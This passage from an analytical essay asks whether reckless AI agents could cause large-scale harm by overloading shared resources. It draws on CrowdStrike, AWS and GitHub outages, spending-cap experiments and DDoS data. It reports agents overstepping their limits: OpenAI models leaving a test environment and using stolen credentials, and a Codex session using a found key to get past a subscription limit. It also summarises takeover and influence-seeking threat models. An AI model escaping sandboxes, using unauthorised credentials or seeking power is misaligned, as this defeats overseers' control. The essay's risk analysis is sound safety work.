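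Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage did so much damage because many of those devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

The CrowdStrike outage also affected hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. The researchers detected them because they were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours to spot ransomware attacks. In scans of systems that share patient records, outages rose from an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks to 128 on the day of the CrowdStrike update, which makes coincidence unlikely.

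Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. More than half had no bearing on care or could not be identified. Most hospitals' services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. Tully and colleagues could detect only that a system had stopped responding to connections from outside. They could not tell whether staff found a way to keep working, and they did not measure what happened to patients.

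Airlines took longer to recover. Delta, the worst affected, cancelled thousands of flights and returned to normal on 25 July, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. Delta's chief executive put its loss at $500 million. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), an analysis by a cyber insurer, estimates that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. About a quarter of them were disrupted, including every airline on the list and roughly three-quarters of the health companies and banks. The estimate comes from a model and omits losses that spread to other firms, so the true total was probably higher.

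The update briefly reached the society level because it disrupted hospitals, banks, transport and emergency services on the same day. But on the available evidence it fell short of large-scale harm, since most hospital outages were short and $5.4 billion is about half a percent of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's example.

### Five conditions for a disaster

Reckless agents would have to do something similar by overloading a system rather than breaking it. The best case that they could do large-scale harm requires five conditions to hold together:

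1. Enough agents have access to a shared resource to exhaust it.
2. Their demand rises at the same time.
3. The overload sustains itself after its trigger has gone.
4. Essential services depend on the overloaded part.
5. Recovery takes longer than those services' backup supplies last.

Agents already have enough access to help overload a large software service, as GitHub's outages showed. Banks and other operators of more sensitive systems usually restrict access more tightly, but agents can reach systems that nobody meant to open to them. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* describes how OpenAI's models left a test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed the test environment's lax security. If Misra is right,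 ordinary security improvements would fix the problem, but operators who rely on such environments may still underestimate how many systems their agents can reach.

The evidence that many agents' demand could rise at once comes mostly from experiments with small groups of agents, and nobody has measured how correlated their demand is in real use. A shared model could also make a surge harder to recognise. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when agents built on the same model fail together, this can look like agreement. If a thousand agents all conclude that they need more servers, an operator may take this as confirmation that they do.

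The evidence is strongest for self-sustaining overloads, because they have happened at large companies, as in the AWS outage of October 2025. But engineers usually ended them within a day.

CrowdStrike's update showed how many essential services can depend on one supplier, but an overload caused by agents might affect different services. The update crashed computers inside hospitals, while agents are more likely to exhaust a cloud provider's servers. Parametrix reports that healthcare companies were less exposed in its analyses of outages at AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. However, it also recommends using cloud systems for critical operations, because companies that used them recovered faster from the CrowdStrike failure. If hospitals follow that advice, an overloaded cloud provider could do them more harm.

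Some backups run out much sooner than others. A home oxygen machine may have a battery that lasts a few hours, while a hospital that loses its computers can work on paper for much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, says that hospitals that have to switch to paper after a cyberattack use it for an average of more than 24 days. Care gets worse in the meantime. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review that draws partly on staff's social media posts, describes laboratory fridge failures that limited the supply of blood products and paging system failures that delayed life-saving treatment.

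Electricity is harder to replace. After Hurricane Irma, Florida nursing-home residents whose homes lost power had about 24% higher odds of dying within a week than residents whose homes did not, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. The homes that lost power may have differed in other ways, including how badly the storm hit them, but the result fits what happened in New York.

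Of the conditions for large-scale harm, slow recovery would be the hardest for agents to cause. An overload leaves machines and data intact, so engineers can often end it remotely by refusing requests. They don't have to visit each computer, as they did after the CrowdStrike update, or rebuild systems that an attacker has encrypted. An overload would be much more dangerous if it set off a blackout, because a power outage can start killing people within a day.

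### Why the links between the conditions matter

Five unlikely conditions might seem to make a disaster almost impossible. That is true only if they are independent. The chance that all five hold is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4),

where the bar means "given that". Each term after the first is the chance that a condition holds once the earlier ones do, and it may be far higher than the chance that the condition holds on an ordinary day.

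Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions holds in 10% of incidents where agents overconsume resources. If the conditions are independent, all five hold in 0.1⁵ of these incidents, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5% of incidents happen during a shared stress, such as a heatwave or the failure of a large cloud provider, and that each condition then holds 80% of the time. To keep the overall figure at 10%, each must hold in about 6.3% of the other incidents. If the conditions are otherwise independent, the chance of all five becomes

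0.05 × 0.8⁵ + 0.95 × 0.063⁵ ≈ 0.016,

or about one in 61.

| How the conditions are related | Chance of each condition | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Shared stress raises each to 50% | 10% | About 1 in 640 |
| Shared stress raises each to 80% | 10% | About 1 in 61 |
| All five always occur together | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The table shows that someone who measured the chance of each of the five conditions perfectly, but studied them separately, could still misjudge their combined chance by a factor of ten thousand. Its inputs are invented, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is.

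The same event can make an outage both more likely and more harmful. A heatwave raises demand for electricity, which leaves the grid with less spare capacity, and it also makes a power cut more deadly. If a cloud provider fails, many agents can switch to its rivals at once, while engineers lose the systems they need for repairs.

But meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. The services whose failure would kill people fastest tend to have the most backup, and a surge from a million agents is easier to notice than one from a thousand.

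Protections can fail together, just as the conditions can occur together. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about techniques for keeping AI systems safe. Developers layer these techniques in the hope that one will hold if another fails, but the layers help much less if the same circumstances defeat them all. In the 80% example, keeping just one condition at 10% during the stress would reduce the chance of disaster from one in 61 to about one in 490. A clinic could do this with a generator and paper records that work without any outside network.

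### Exhaustion without a crash

A resource can also run down over years, with no sudden failure to alert anyone. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about this that ends in human extinction. It begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software works so well that it soon manages staff directly, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

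People benefit for a long time because goods become plentiful and cheap. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the records they need to follow what is going on. Lawsuits fail because consumers get low prices. By the time people agree that the firms are not serving people's long-term interests, their facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines do not, gradually run out.

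Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with strict rules fall behind and relax them. Critch argues that competition drives the process whichever company takes each step, so correcting or shutting down one firm would not stop it. People would have to change the terms on which firms compete.

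The main objection is that the story leaves out why firms would stop serving their owners. Shareholders need water and air, so a company's AI that does what they want should protect those supplies. If it doesn't, the AI has the wrong goals, and such an AI could do harm even without competition. A defender can reply that firms gradually stop serving their owners because they compete on speed. A board that reviews its AI's decisions every week loses business to one that reviews them every year, so each board gives up a little control, although all of them would prefer that nobody did.

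That reply is plausible for the loss of control but less so for the loss of water. Scarcity normally raises prices, so a firm could make money by supplying whatever people were short of, at least while they still had money to spend. Keeping people alive would also cost a highly productive economy very little, so a firm that paid its share should not fall far behind. For the scenario to happen, competition would have to be so fierce that even a tiny disadvantage would put a firm out of business, and governments would have to fail for years to restrict the use of land and water, as they already do now.

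Even if Critch is right, the production web is a different danger from reckless exhaustion. The firms in the story accumulate and defend facilities indefinitely, which is power-seeking even if no single system planned it. Nobody can switch the firms off, either.

A milder form of slow exhaustion can happen without power-seeking. If agents' everyday use grows a little faster than capacity, spare capacity shrinks for months, but every service works normally until a heatwave or a routine software update requires the capacity that is gone. GitHub's outage of 6 August 2026 followed this pattern, with developers' test jobs at stake. The stakes would be much higher if a hospital network or a power grid lost its spare capacity in the same way.

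### Failures that combine

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a "correlated automation failure", a sudden disaster in a world that has already handed much of its work to AI. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts a few automated systems in conditions unlike those they were trained for, and they fail. Their failure makes conditions more unfamiliar for other systems, which also fail, while frightened people make mistakes too.

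Part of this account applies to reckless agents. An agent trained on working websites and servers that tolerate its requests may behave badly when half of its tools return errors, as agents often did when they met simulated errors in Jha and colleagues' tests. But Christiano expects the worst outcome only if some of the systems seek influence. They would behave well while that served them, then stop once people could no longer recover from a collapse. In his account, the main difference from an ordinary accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and people probably couldn't get rid of them. Reckless agents would leave damage, possibly a great deal of it, but they wouldn't try to stop people from repairing it.

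Christiano also gives a possible reason not to be reassured by small, quickly corrected failures. If people become good at fixing these, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to prepare for a large one.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) asks whether several AI harms could combine into a catastrophe that none would cause alone. The argument is that AI will do several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that the total could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales assumes that power is initially spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for them to follow, and that no AI has an insatiable goal like making endless paperclips. Reckless agents could exist under these assumptions, and Bales lists accidental blackouts and hospital shutdowns among the possible harms.

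The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, disinformation could make it harder to agree on what is wrong, and wealthy people could shield themselves and lose interest in a solution. The most relevant point for resource exhaustion is that institutions also have limited capacity. Bales points to Britain during the Covid pandemic, when the health service at times had little to spare for anything else. A cloud overload could last longer if it occurred while engineers and officials were busy with a cyberattack.

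Covid is evidence that a crisis can use up a society's reserves, but not that AI will cause several crises at once. Bales claims only that a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. The catastrophe Bales considers would also threaten humanity's future, which is much worse than large-scale harm. An overload during another emergency could kill thousands of people without posing such a threat, and that possibility depends only on the second part of the argument.

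One harm can also limit others. Bales notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other kinds of harm. On a smaller scale, CrowdStrike responded to its failure by releasing such updates in stages, so that a bad one should crash a few machines before it reaches the rest, and by letting customers decide how to install them.

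## Would limits keep the damage local, and would people stop it in time?

A working spending cap can stop a runaway agent within seconds, and engineers have ended most large overloads within a day. But many agents run without such a cap, and limits on individual users do not limit their combined use. Services have also tended to take a long time to return to normal after people fixed the cause of an outage.

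### Agents slow down when a service does

An agent that exhausts a service it needs also slows itself down. Most agents wait for one answer before taking the next step, so longer delays mean fewer requests. If an agent spends z seconds between receiving an answer and sending its next request, and the service takes W seconds to answer, N agents together send

N / (z + W)

requests per second.

Suppose 1,000 agents each wait for an answer, then spend nine seconds before sending their next request. If the service answered in one second, as it normally does, they would send 100 requests per second. If it can process only 50, the response time W rises until 1,000 / (9 + W) = 50, which gives W = 11 seconds. Each step then takes 20 seconds instead of 10, but the queue stops growing. In the earlier model, the queue grew without limit because new requests kept arriving however long the wait.

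This brake fails if the agents give up too soon. With a ten-second timeout, most requests would expire just before their answers arrived, which could start a retry storm. Sub-agents also weaken the brake. If each of the 1,000 agents hands its work to five sub-agents, 5,000 sub-agents compete for the service and the delay rises to 91 seconds.

Other users of the service, such as a hospital's software, wait as long as the agents do. Some agents don't need the resource they exhaust. The agent that planned to scan DN42 had rented its own servers, so it could have kept sending traffic while the members' small machines failed.

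### What limits on each user leave open

A prepaid balance reliably protects an agent's owner from a large bill, because the service stops when the money runs out. But it doesn't limit how quickly the agent spends the money. If a million users each spend $20 of credit over a month, they spend about $27,000 an hour on average. They could also all spend it in the same hour, which would send the service $20 million worth of requests.

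Rate limits slow each user down, but they rule out an overload only if the provider can serve everyone at the limit simultaneously, and providers rarely have that much capacity. In the earlier example, a million agents were each active a tenth of the time, and the service could handle 120,000 at once. A limit of one active request per agent would still allow a million simultaneous requests. To guarantee that no overload could occur, the provider would have to limit each agent to being active 12% of the time and stagger their turns. It would then turn away an agent with an unusually busy hour even when the service was half empty.

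A limit on total requests avoids this problem. The service accepts 120,000 requests and refuses the rest, whoever sent them. The provider then has to choose whom to refuse, and it can put hospitals ahead of hobbyists only if it has sorted its customers by priority beforehand. Refusing a request must also take much less work than answering it, or many retrying agents can overload the part of the system that refuses requests.

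Prices ration capacity too, although a reckless agent ignores them unless its instructions mention cost. A fixed budget forces it to use less as prices rise, because a doubled price halves what the budget will buy. But rising prices favour whoever can pay most, who may not be the user with the greatest need.

An agent that reaches a limit on one route may also switch to another. One Codex session that reached the limit of its user's subscription found a key in its working folder and used it to continue at the metered rate. *Bounded Autonomy* proposes a design that would prevent this by sending every call to a model or tool through a gateway that holds the credentials, so the agent has no keys of its own. Each part of a task gets a single token budget, which retries and new plans do not renew. Interrupted work can continue only by drawing on a shared recovery pool that never refills. A company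 could use this design for agents whose connections it controls, but the design would not protect it from anyone else's agents.

### Tests of spending caps

A cap can fail even when the software checks it before every purchase. In Khan's experiment, three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call to the model cost 23 units. The software recorded the cost of a call only when the answer came back. The second and third sub-agents checked the balance while the first was still waiting for its answer, so all three saw the full 60 units. All three calls went ahead and cost 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 runs.

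The repaired version reserved money before each call. The first sub-agent reserved 31 units, a cautious estimate of the cost, which left 29. The software refused the other two because they could not reserve 31, so total spending stayed at 23. Giving each sub-agent its own 20 units also kept spending under the cap, but only because 20 was too little for any of them to start. When Khan raised the cap to 100, each sub-agent had 33 units, and all three finished for a total of 69.

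Khan used settings that made the runs almost identical, so the 30 failures in 30 runs show that the fault is repeatable but don't measure how often it occurs in real software. The excess was only 15%, but it would grow with the number of sub-agents that check the budget before the first charge registers. A thousand sub-agents at 23 units each could spend a total of 383 times the cap.

Commonly used tools did no better on a different task, in which a single agent kept retrying. Khan gave five of them a two-cent cap, and all five exceeded it in 30 of 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps rather than the money spent. In a related test with other models, that kind of limit let spending reach nearly 14 times the cap. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call, so they stopped one call too late. Khan's own software estimated the cost before each call and never exceeded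 the cap. A four-line counter that made the same estimate did equally well, so this part of the problem is easy to fix.

The fix blocks some work that the budget could have covered, because it estimates costs cautiously. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. In a trial with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, the software completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and left almost a fifth of the money unspent. The guarantee doesn't extend to models that reason at length before answering, since some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the agent's software can't limit in advance. For those models, the provider has to enforce the main limit.

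Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured how much useful work a fixed spending cap can prevent. They studied attacks in which a malicious tool returns long text that the agent rereads at every step, adding to the bill each time. Attacked sessions cost up to $3.40, while harmless ones never cost more than $0.025. With a fixed cap of $0.10, agents using the model Mistral Small 4 completed 13 of 24 legitimate long tasks, compared with 22 when the software released more money as the agent made progress. The test was small, but it suggests why an operator might set a cap high or leave it off.

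Zhang and colleagues also scanned 3,830 public code projects for the servers and connections that link agents to tools. Only 71, about 2%, had any visible safeguard of the four kinds they looked for, and none had all four. An agent's own software may impose a cap that the tool server lacks, so the share of agents without protection is probably well below 98%. But Khan's catalogue includes popular agent projects with no working budget control, so operators can't assume their agents have one.

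### Lessons from deliberate floods

Attackers try to overload internet services every day with distributed denial-of-service attacks, or traffic floods, in which many hijacked devices send traffic to a target until it can't serve anyone else. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) describes a record flood that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, blocked it automatically. The article dates the flood to November 2025, while TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* gives 19 December.

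The record flood was 1,570 times larger than the 20 gigabits per second that the DN42 agent planned to send. Floods above one terabit per second are now common. Cloudflare counted 935 in the first half of the year (Cloudflare, 2026) and 251 in the third quarter (Cloudflare, 2026). In that quarter, 96% of the floods aimed at networks ended within ten minutes. If the internet withstands deliberate attacks on this scale, careless agents should have trouble doing more damage.

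The damage from floods also seems to stay mostly local. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) covers a report by the security firm Netscout, which recorded more than 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026. Network providers filtered only 23% of them. Providers often concentrate on protecting the equipment that customers share and leave individual customers to buy their own protection. Most of the unfiltered attacks were presumably too small to threaten a whole network, though they may well have knocked out their targets.

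But ordinary services can fail under attacks far smaller than the record ones. By Cloudflare's estimate, 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a single server or website, and 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline. The DN42 agent's plan called for 20 gigabits per second, which is 200 times the smaller figure, and five such agents would reach the larger one. Cloudflare sells protection and so has a reason to stress the danger, but its estimate for a single server is consistent with what the DN42 members feared. Its own 500 terabits per second of capacity protects only its customers, whose sites make up a little over a fifth of the web.

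Floods are also brief partly because attackers choose to keep them short. The order form of every attack-for-hire service in Netscout's review defaulted to 60 seconds, whereas a retry loop has no such timer. Some attackers do persist, and the longest flood of one common type in the third quarter lasted almost 50 hours. Even a short burst can cause network faults that take hours or days to clear, according to Cloudflare.

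The volume of traffic matters less when the traffic looks legitimate. During GitHub's outage of 17 August, a bug in a code editor produced up to 100,000 requests per second for login credentials, which kept a service down for hours. Cloudflare has handled floods about 2,000 times as large, of up to 205 million requests per second. A defender can block a flood from hijacked televisions without hurting anyone who wants the service, but the GitHub requests came from real customers' software, so blocking them also locked those customers out. Agents with valid accounts would pose the same problem, because their unnecessary requests may look exactly like their necessary ones.

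Attackers already evade filters with a method called carpet bombing. They spread traffic across many addresses in one network, so that each address receives too little to raise an alarm but the total overwhelms the network. Agents could do the same by accident, even if each stayed within its own limit. Some floods have also disabled parts of routers and cut off customers who were not targets.

### What a late bill costs

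If a problem does damage at a steady rate, the total is

loss = rate × (detection lag + time to stop + time to recover).

When the harm is a bill, recovery adds nothing to it, because the charges end when the machines stop. The DN42 agent, for example, cost about $272 an hour for about 24 hours.

Watching the bill more closely would have helped little. InfoQ explains that AWS Budgets, a tool for controlling spending, relies on the same billing data, which can arrive a day late, so a limit based on it can take effect after the money is spent. AWS's activity log shows within minutes that someone has rented a server, so an operator who sets an alert on that log can respond within the hour.

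The table applies the formula to the DN42 agent and to the accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour. For the accounting agent, it assumes a rate of $50,000 an hour.

| Control | DN42 agent | Accounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bill noticed after 24 hours | $6,531 | $1.2 million |
| Activity alert, agent stopped after 30 minutes | $136 | $25,000 |
| Hourly cap of $50, nobody notices for 24 hours | $1,200 | $1,200 |
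| Prepaid balance of $50 | $50 | $50 |

With the alert, the loss still depends on how fast the agent spends, but the hourly cap limits both agents to the same $50 loss in an hour. The DN42 agent reaches the cap after 11 minutes and the accounting agent in less than four seconds. Because the cap resets every hour, an unattended agent can keep losing $50 an hour. These figures also assume that the software enforces the cap immediately. A cap based on day-old billing data would limit the loss no better than the bill does.

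InfoQ also reports that a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day after thieves stole its keys and used them to run AI models. Anyone monitoring the agency's use of those models would have seen the jump at once. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the theft, recommends blocking expensive machines in advance, so that an agent can rent only small ones.

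Damage often grows faster than the steady rate in the formula. Suppose an agent spends $10 in its first hour and its sub-agents double the spending every hour after that. The total is $630 after 6 hours and $40,950 after 12, so doubling the delay multiplies the loss by 65. Harm to people can also start late and then rise sharply. A power cut may do little medical harm until batteries run down, after which every hour is far more dangerous.

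### How quickly people stopped past failures

Overconsumption slows responses and raises bills, so people should notice it early. The failures in earlier sections, most of which did not involve agents, give mixed support for this. All times in the table run from the start of the problem.

| Case | Noticed after | Under control after | Back to normal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's product-matching project | Five months | Not stated | No outage reported |
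| DN42 scan | About 24 hours | About 24 hours | No outage reported |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Minutes | About 45 minutes | Firm needed a rescue |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 13 minutes, automatically | 13 minutes | About 30 minutes for most shares |
| Virginia data centres, July 2026 | Not stated | 9 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| AWS outage, 2025 | Under an hour | 2 h 37 min for the original fault | 14 h 32 min |
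| GitHub, 17 August 2026 | Not stated | About 3 hours for most services | 7 h 47 min |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Not stated | 78 minutes | 5 days for 97% of machines |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Not stated | Not before the collapse, which took about 32 seconds | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

Problems went unnoticed longest when the harm was mainly financial. People notice a large outage quickly because users complain, and most of the outage happens after that. Engineers at AWS had fixed the original fault less than a fifth of the way through the disruption. Better monitoring alone would therefore do more to reduce bills than to shorten dangerous outages.

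Early detection can still limit how far a failure spreads. If CrowdStrike had withdrawn its update after ten minutes, fewer machines would have needed repair, though each repair would have taken just as long. In the formula, earlier detection lowers the rate of loss but not the recovery time. The Iberian blackout is the exception that matters most for public safety, because it happened in half a minute, too fast for anyone to intervene.

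### Businesses that can't switch their agents off

The owner of a reckless agent may have a reason to keep it running, even though the agent itself has no reason to resist being stopped. Suppose a company's agents handle all its orders and bring in $10,000 an hour. A fault makes them waste $2,000 an hour of the company's money and cause delays that cost other users of the same network $50,000 an hour. The company still earns $8,000 an hour by leaving the agents on, so the people who could stop them fastest have a reason to wait.

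The company would find it even harder to stop its agents if it had dismissed the staff who used to process orders. Its customers would then rely on the agents for an essential service, so switching them off to prevent one outage would cause another. A hospital or a payment company in this position might reasonably hesitate for hours.

The network's operator can cut off the company instead. That works when the operator can tell which customer is responsible and is willing to interrupt useful work along with the waste. A gentler option is to slow the agents to a tenth of their usual pace, which removes most of the load but keeps urgent orders moving. The operator and the company would need to agree before an emergency which tasks come first.

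### Agents that repair outages

Companies can also use agents to fix problems faster. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, proposes that agents respond first when a computer system fails. They would investigate the alarm, fix what they could and call a person only when they were stuck.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects AI agents to repair systems successfully in many cases, then to fail badly in a complicated one, where they make the problem worse and keep trying to fix it. By the time people step in, they have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed, and they may have to counteract agents that are still making changes. Hochstein doubts that better models will make this less likely. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued their goals in ways no human colleague would have chosen,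 and more capable agents may be even harder to predict.

This is a forecast, and Hochstein cites no outage that has followed this course, but simpler automation has behaved similarly. During the AWS outage, health checks repeatedly removed working equipment from service until engineers turned off the automatic removal. Agents with permission to change many parts of a system could do more damage than a health check, and engineers might have many more changes to undo.

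Average figures can obscure the trade-off between less total disruption and longer individual outages. Suppose a service has 100 faults a year and engineers take an hour to fix each one, for 100 hours of disruption. If agents instead fix 95 of them in five minutes each but make the other five worse, so that those last six hours each, total disruption falls to about 38 hours. An online shop should welcome that change, but a clinic whose backup batteries last four hours should not, because the batteries would have lasted through all of the old outages but would run out during five of the new ones.

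Operators could keep much of the benefit by giving repair agents a deadline. If the fault remains after, say, 15 minutes, the system would stop the agents from changing anything and call an engineer, who could still use the agents to search records. With that rule, the five hard cases might last little longer than they did before, if the agents had not already done something irreversible.

### Do small failures teach people to prevent large ones?

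The case for containment also relies on people learning from failures. If agents cause many small, visible failures, people have many chances to improve their defences before a large one, and some do improve them. Developers fixed several of the overruns in Khan's catalogue on the day they were reported, and CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages after its 2024 failure.

Gradual adoption would give people more time to learn. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of social change to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier statement of this outlook, predicts that transformative effects will take decades. On that view, hospitals and power companies should have years to find out how agents fail before depending on them.

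Kapoor and colleagues do not assume this adaptation will happen by itself. They want serious reform of existing institutions, and they call resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Adoption can also grow faster than an institution can adapt, even when it is trying to. For example, monthly commits on GitHub doubled between April and August 2026, while the company was already carrying out a plan to expand.

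A visible failure doesn't always lead to a lasting repair, either. One report in Khan's catalogue describes a loop in Claude Code and was linked to at least ten others with the same pattern, which users filed between August and December 2025. A fault in another agent project stayed open for more than 13 months, although developers had proposed several fixes. The losses were small and fell on individual users, which may be why nobody treated the faults as urgent.

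Learning also depends on knowing what went wrong. Aviation's databases of accidents and near misses help airlines avoid repeating one another's mistakes. They inspired the AI Incident Database, but it collects its cases from the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 of its incidents, accepts the criticism that news reports are of limited use for learning about technical failures. AWS and GitHub publish much more useful accounts of their outages, but a company whose agent quietly wastes $50,000 has little reason to publish one.

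Safeguards have often come only after a serious failure, which is a reason to doubt that people would learn in time. Jacobson devised his rules for internet traffic after the network had collapsed, and US regulators introduced pauses for individual shares after the flash crash. Yet neither event caused large-scale harm, and the CrowdStrike failure probably didn't either. In each case, people learned from a failure that was serious enough to make them act but still limited enough to recover from. These cases support the view that damage would stay contained more than they undermine it. They are less reassuring about systems such as power grids, where the first serious failure could already be a disaster.

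Virginia's data centres are a good test of whether people would act in time, because their early failures were visible and did no serious harm. Engineers learned within months why the sites had suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid in July 2024. A drop more than twice as large occurred two years later, when the first binding national standards were still months away.

Delay can also lead to worse rules. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will have to resort to more burdensome and less effective measures, such as trying to stop the spread of AI. Something similar happened on a small scale at DN42. Before the scan, it could have required every agent to name a responsible person and stay below a set traffic rate. Afterwards, its members banned all agents, including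 any that would have followed such rules.
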